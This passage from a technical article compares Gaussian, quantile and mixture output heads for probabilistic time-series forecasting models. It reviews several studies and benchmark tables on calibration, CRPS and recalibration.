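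In *EngressionTS*, Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) tested more networks, training 11 types to forecast the next 24 hours of output from 137 solar plants in Alabama, electricity use by 370 customers, and road occupancy at 963 sensors around San Francisco. They propose adding random noise to a network's inputs and training it to produce sample paths, and they compare this method with several baselines, including a Gaussian likelihood and quantile regression at nine levels. Their method had the lowest CRPS for most networks on the solar and electricity data, but the table compares only the Gaussian and quantile versions.

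| Dataset | Networks where quantiles had the lower CRPS | Median CRPS, Gaussian | Median CRPS, quantiles | Best CRPS, Gaussian | Best CRPS, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 7 of 11 | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.366 | 0.301 |
| Electricity | 8 of 11 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Traffic | 9 of 11 | 0.228 | 0.153 | 0.086 | 0.094 |

Quantile regression did better in 24 of the 33 pairs. However, the best Gaussian network beat the best quantile network on two of the three datasets, which matters because a forecaster who tries several networks will use the best one. BlockLSTM, a recurrent network, did better with the Gaussian likelihood on all three datasets.

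Where Gaussian forecasts did worst against quantile forecasts, the cause looks more like failed training than a wrong distribution shape. On the electricity data, the Transformer's mean absolute error was 379 with the Gaussian likelihood and 99 with quantiles, so the centre of the Gaussian forecast was also far off. Training on the Gaussian likelihood can stall, and every network used default settings and 30 passes over the data. The ten repetitions changed only the random draws at prediction time, so one unlucky training run could explain any single gap.

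Tomar and colleagues also report the coverage of 95% intervals, but their quantile levels run only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the widest interval available from the quantile networks is an 80% interval. The typical network covered 92% to 94% of outcomes with a Gaussian and about 80% with quantiles, which is almost exactly what an 80% interval should cover.

### Why foundation models avoid a single Gaussian

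Developers train a time-series foundation model once, on a large mixed collection of series. A user can then supply the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without retraining (zero-shot forecasting). The model typically rescales the history, cuts it into short patches (often 32 values each), and passes them through a Transformer or similar network (the body), then through an output head.

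Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, trained such a model on 132 real datasets, with about 4.5 million series and 230 billion observations, plus millions of artificial series. With so much data, the Gaussian loses its main advantage, that two parameters are easier to estimate than many quantiles.

The Gaussian forecast's disadvantage grows when one network is trained on many time series. A Gaussian head can change its mean and spread from one series to the next, but not its shape. The same head has to forecast national electricity demand, whose errors are close to normal; the occupancy of a road lane, which lies between 0 and 1; and sales of a spare part that sells nothing in most months. Developers have to choose the distribution before they know which series a user will supply. Van Belle and colleagues remark that forecasters have often chosen the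 distribution for mathematical convenience instead of evidence.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models by the form of their output. The table adds Toto 2.0.

| Output | Examples | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | Lag-Llama (Student's t), Moirai 1 and Toto 1 (mixtures) | negative log-likelihood |
| Probabilities of bins | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS | classification loss |
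| Quantiles at fixed levels | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex, YingLong, Toto 2.0 | pinball loss |
| Sampled paths | Sundial, TimeDiT | losses for generative models |

None of the parametric examples uses a single Gaussian. Early versions of Moirai, Toto and Chronos used other forms of predictive distribution, and later versions use quantiles. Google's TimesFM-3 returns the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and uses the median as its point forecast, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

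Meyer and colleagues also find that most foundation models now report quantiles at fixed levels. They explain that quantiles are simpler and take less compute because the model doesn't need to draw samples. A fixed grid limits what users can learn about the tails, so Wu and colleagues chose a network that takes the level as an input.

A method's popularity doesn't show that it is more accurate, and Besher and colleagues found no single type of probabilistic forecast that was best across their experiments. Benchmarks may also favour quantile models by scoring forecasts with the loss these models train on, as the forecasting competitions did.

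### Why Toto changed its output

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, used a mixture of Student's t distributions for the forecasts of its first Toto model, then switched away from it for practical reasons. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that the mixture worked well at that model's size. In larger models, it became numerically unstable when the network's internal values grew large, and training diverged when predictions came close to zero.

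Training on a likelihood can produce very large gradients when the predicted scale is small. In a simplified example, a server's error rate is almost constant, so the network predicts a scale of 0.001, and the outcome misses the predicted centre by 0.01. The gradient for the centre is 10,000 under a Gaussian likelihood and about 390 under a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. Under pinball loss, the gradient for a quantile between the 0.1 and 0.9 levels never exceeds 0.9 in magnitude.

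Toto 2.0 predicts the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, trains on their average pinball loss, and sorts them at prediction time. With this loss, a predicted quantile that is too low by 100 gets the same gradient as one that is too low by 1. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this leaves AdamW, the usual optimiser for large networks, with little information for choosing the size of each step, so they switched to NorMuon, which rescales the update for each neuron.

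Toto 2.0 is a family of five models, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and each forecast better than the next smaller one. Switching the output from a mixture to quantiles helped make this possible, but it doesn't follow that quantiles are more accurate, because Toto 2.0 also has new training data, a new optimiser and a different way of producing long forecasts.

### Five models with new heads

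Comparisons between finished models have the same problem. Wen and colleagues used a standard Transformer with quantile outputs to match the leading models on GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark. Hiding longer stretches of each series during training cut their model's CRPS by 7%, and giving it a longer history cut it by 4%. Differences of this size could easily hide the effect of the output head.

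Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the cleanest test so far. They took five pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong), all with quantile heads, and kept the bodies fixed. For each body they trained four new heads on the same artificial collection, TSMixup, which consists of random mixtures of real series:

- a quantile head, as a control
- a Gaussian
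- a Student's t distribution
- a mixture of a Gaussian, a Student's t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution

They then forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets that played no part in training the new heads.

| Dataset | Series | Interval between values |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google reviews, by category | 239 | one hour |
| Shop sales, by department and shop | 70 | one day |
| Blood glucose of volunteers | 16 | five minutes |
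| Heart rate during meditation | 6 | one second |
| Crime reports in New York's boroughs | 5 | one day |
| US patents, by field | 83 | one month |

They measured the average calibration error over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. To find the direction of the error, they subtracted the actual coverage of the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals from the stated coverage and averaged the differences. A negative average means that the intervals contain more outcomes than stated, so the model is under-confident.

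The retrained quantile heads forecast as well as the originals, so replacing a head did not by itself make the forecasts worse. The quantile, Student's t and mixture heads had very similar calibration error on every dataset. The Gaussian heads were consistently under-confident and in most cases had a higher calibration error. Mixtures of five Gaussians and of five Student's t distributions were also about as well calibrated as the quantile heads. The median forecasts had nearly the same error for all heads, so the Gaussian heads' higher calibration error came from the spread and shape of their distributions. He and Zhang likewise found that a mixture beat a single Gaussian on monthly stock returns.

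Adler and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian isn't flexible enough. Heavy tails make a Gaussian too wide in the middle, and they could produce a large calibration error by themselves. Suppose forecast errors follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a Gaussian has exactly the right mean and standard deviation. Its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals contain 31%, 57%, 76% and 89% of outcomes, an average excess of 13 percentage points. Its calibration error is 0.058.

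The test has several limits:

- **No tails.** With heavy-tailed errors, a head that is under-confident between the 0.1 and 0.9 levels can still be overconfident about extremes. Adler and colleagues suggest that later work test levels such as 0.001 and 0.999.
- **Bodies built for quantiles.** All five bodies had learned together with a quantile head. A body trained with a Gaussian head from the start might suit it better.
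- **One way to fit the Gaussian.** In the heavy-tailed example, a Gaussian fitted by minimum CRPS instead of maximum likelihood has an average excess of only about 2 points, so a different loss might have removed most of the gap in the levels tested.

Adler and colleagues also trained N-BEATS, a baseline network, separately on each of six datasets. It did better with quantile loss than with a normal distribution on all six, but they chose between the two versions by quantile loss, which favours the version trained on it.

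ARIMA, a classical model with normal errors, gave intervals that were far too wide on five of the six datasets, but the normal distribution was probably not the cause. Its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been even on artificial data of pure normal noise. A correctly fitted ARIMA with normal quantiles would be almost perfect on that data, so the fault probably lies in how the researchers converted its output into quantiles.

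### Fourteen finished models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) benchmarks 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, including energy, traffic, weather and sales data. It measures calibration at the same nine levels, but in three increasingly strict ways.

**Pooled error** combines all forecast steps before comparing the quantile levels with the outcomes, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose 6% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile in forecasts for tomorrow, and 14% in the same number of forecasts for the day after. The pooled share is 10%, so the pooled error is zero.

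**Error per step** compares them separately at each step and averages the results. In this example it is 4 percentage points.

**Error by forecast value** also measures error separately for high and low forecasts. The model Moirai-Small looked well calibrated on hourly air pollution by the pooled measure, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. The errors at low predictions had the opposite sign, so the two cancelled out in the average.

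The table shows selected models, averaged over the 55 configurations.

| Model | Output | Pooled error | Error per step | Error by forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | mixture | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| Moirai-Small | mixture | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
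| TabPFN-TS | bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | sampled paths | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The best mixture and the best quantile model have almost the same pooled error. Averaged over the five models of each kind, the mixtures have lower pooled error (0.052 against 0.058), while the quantile models have lower error by forecast value (0.121 against 0.123). These gaps are too small to favour either kind. The weakest model is Sundial, whose 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes.

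All five mixture models belong to the Moirai family, which combines normal, Student's t, log-normal and negative binomial distributions. The benchmark is therefore evidence for flexible parametric families, but it doesn't test a single Gaussian. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output head, unlike the experiment by Adler and colleagues.

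### What recalibration corrects

The researchers also tested whether held-out data could be used to correct the forecasts. For the 42 configurations with enough data, they fitted a correction on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on the later ones. Isotonic regression cut the pooled error by 37% on average, the error per step by 19%, and the error by forecast value by 15%.

The correction sometimes made a large difference. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle covered 77% of later outcomes before the correction and 91% after it. The worst models generally improved the most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for TimesFM, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

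Correcting on past data reduced the pooled error by 37%, compared with 67% when the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period. Errors therefore seem to drift over time, and a forecaster who has only past data should expect the smaller reduction.

The correction can't remove errors that cancel in the average, because it applies the same change to every forecast. In the two-day example, lowering the quantile until 10% of outcomes fall below it on the day after tomorrow would leave fewer than 6% below it tomorrow. The benchmark includes a proof that a single correction can't reduce the error per step below half the difference between the original error per step and the original pooled error. In the example, at least 2 of the 4 percentage points of error per step must remain.

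Errors that depend on the forecast value also remained after the correction. For the pollution forecasts, the gap between the error by forecast value and the error per step fell only from 0.041 to 0.038. Removing this gap would require a correction that differs between high and low forecasts, and so enough held-out data at each end.
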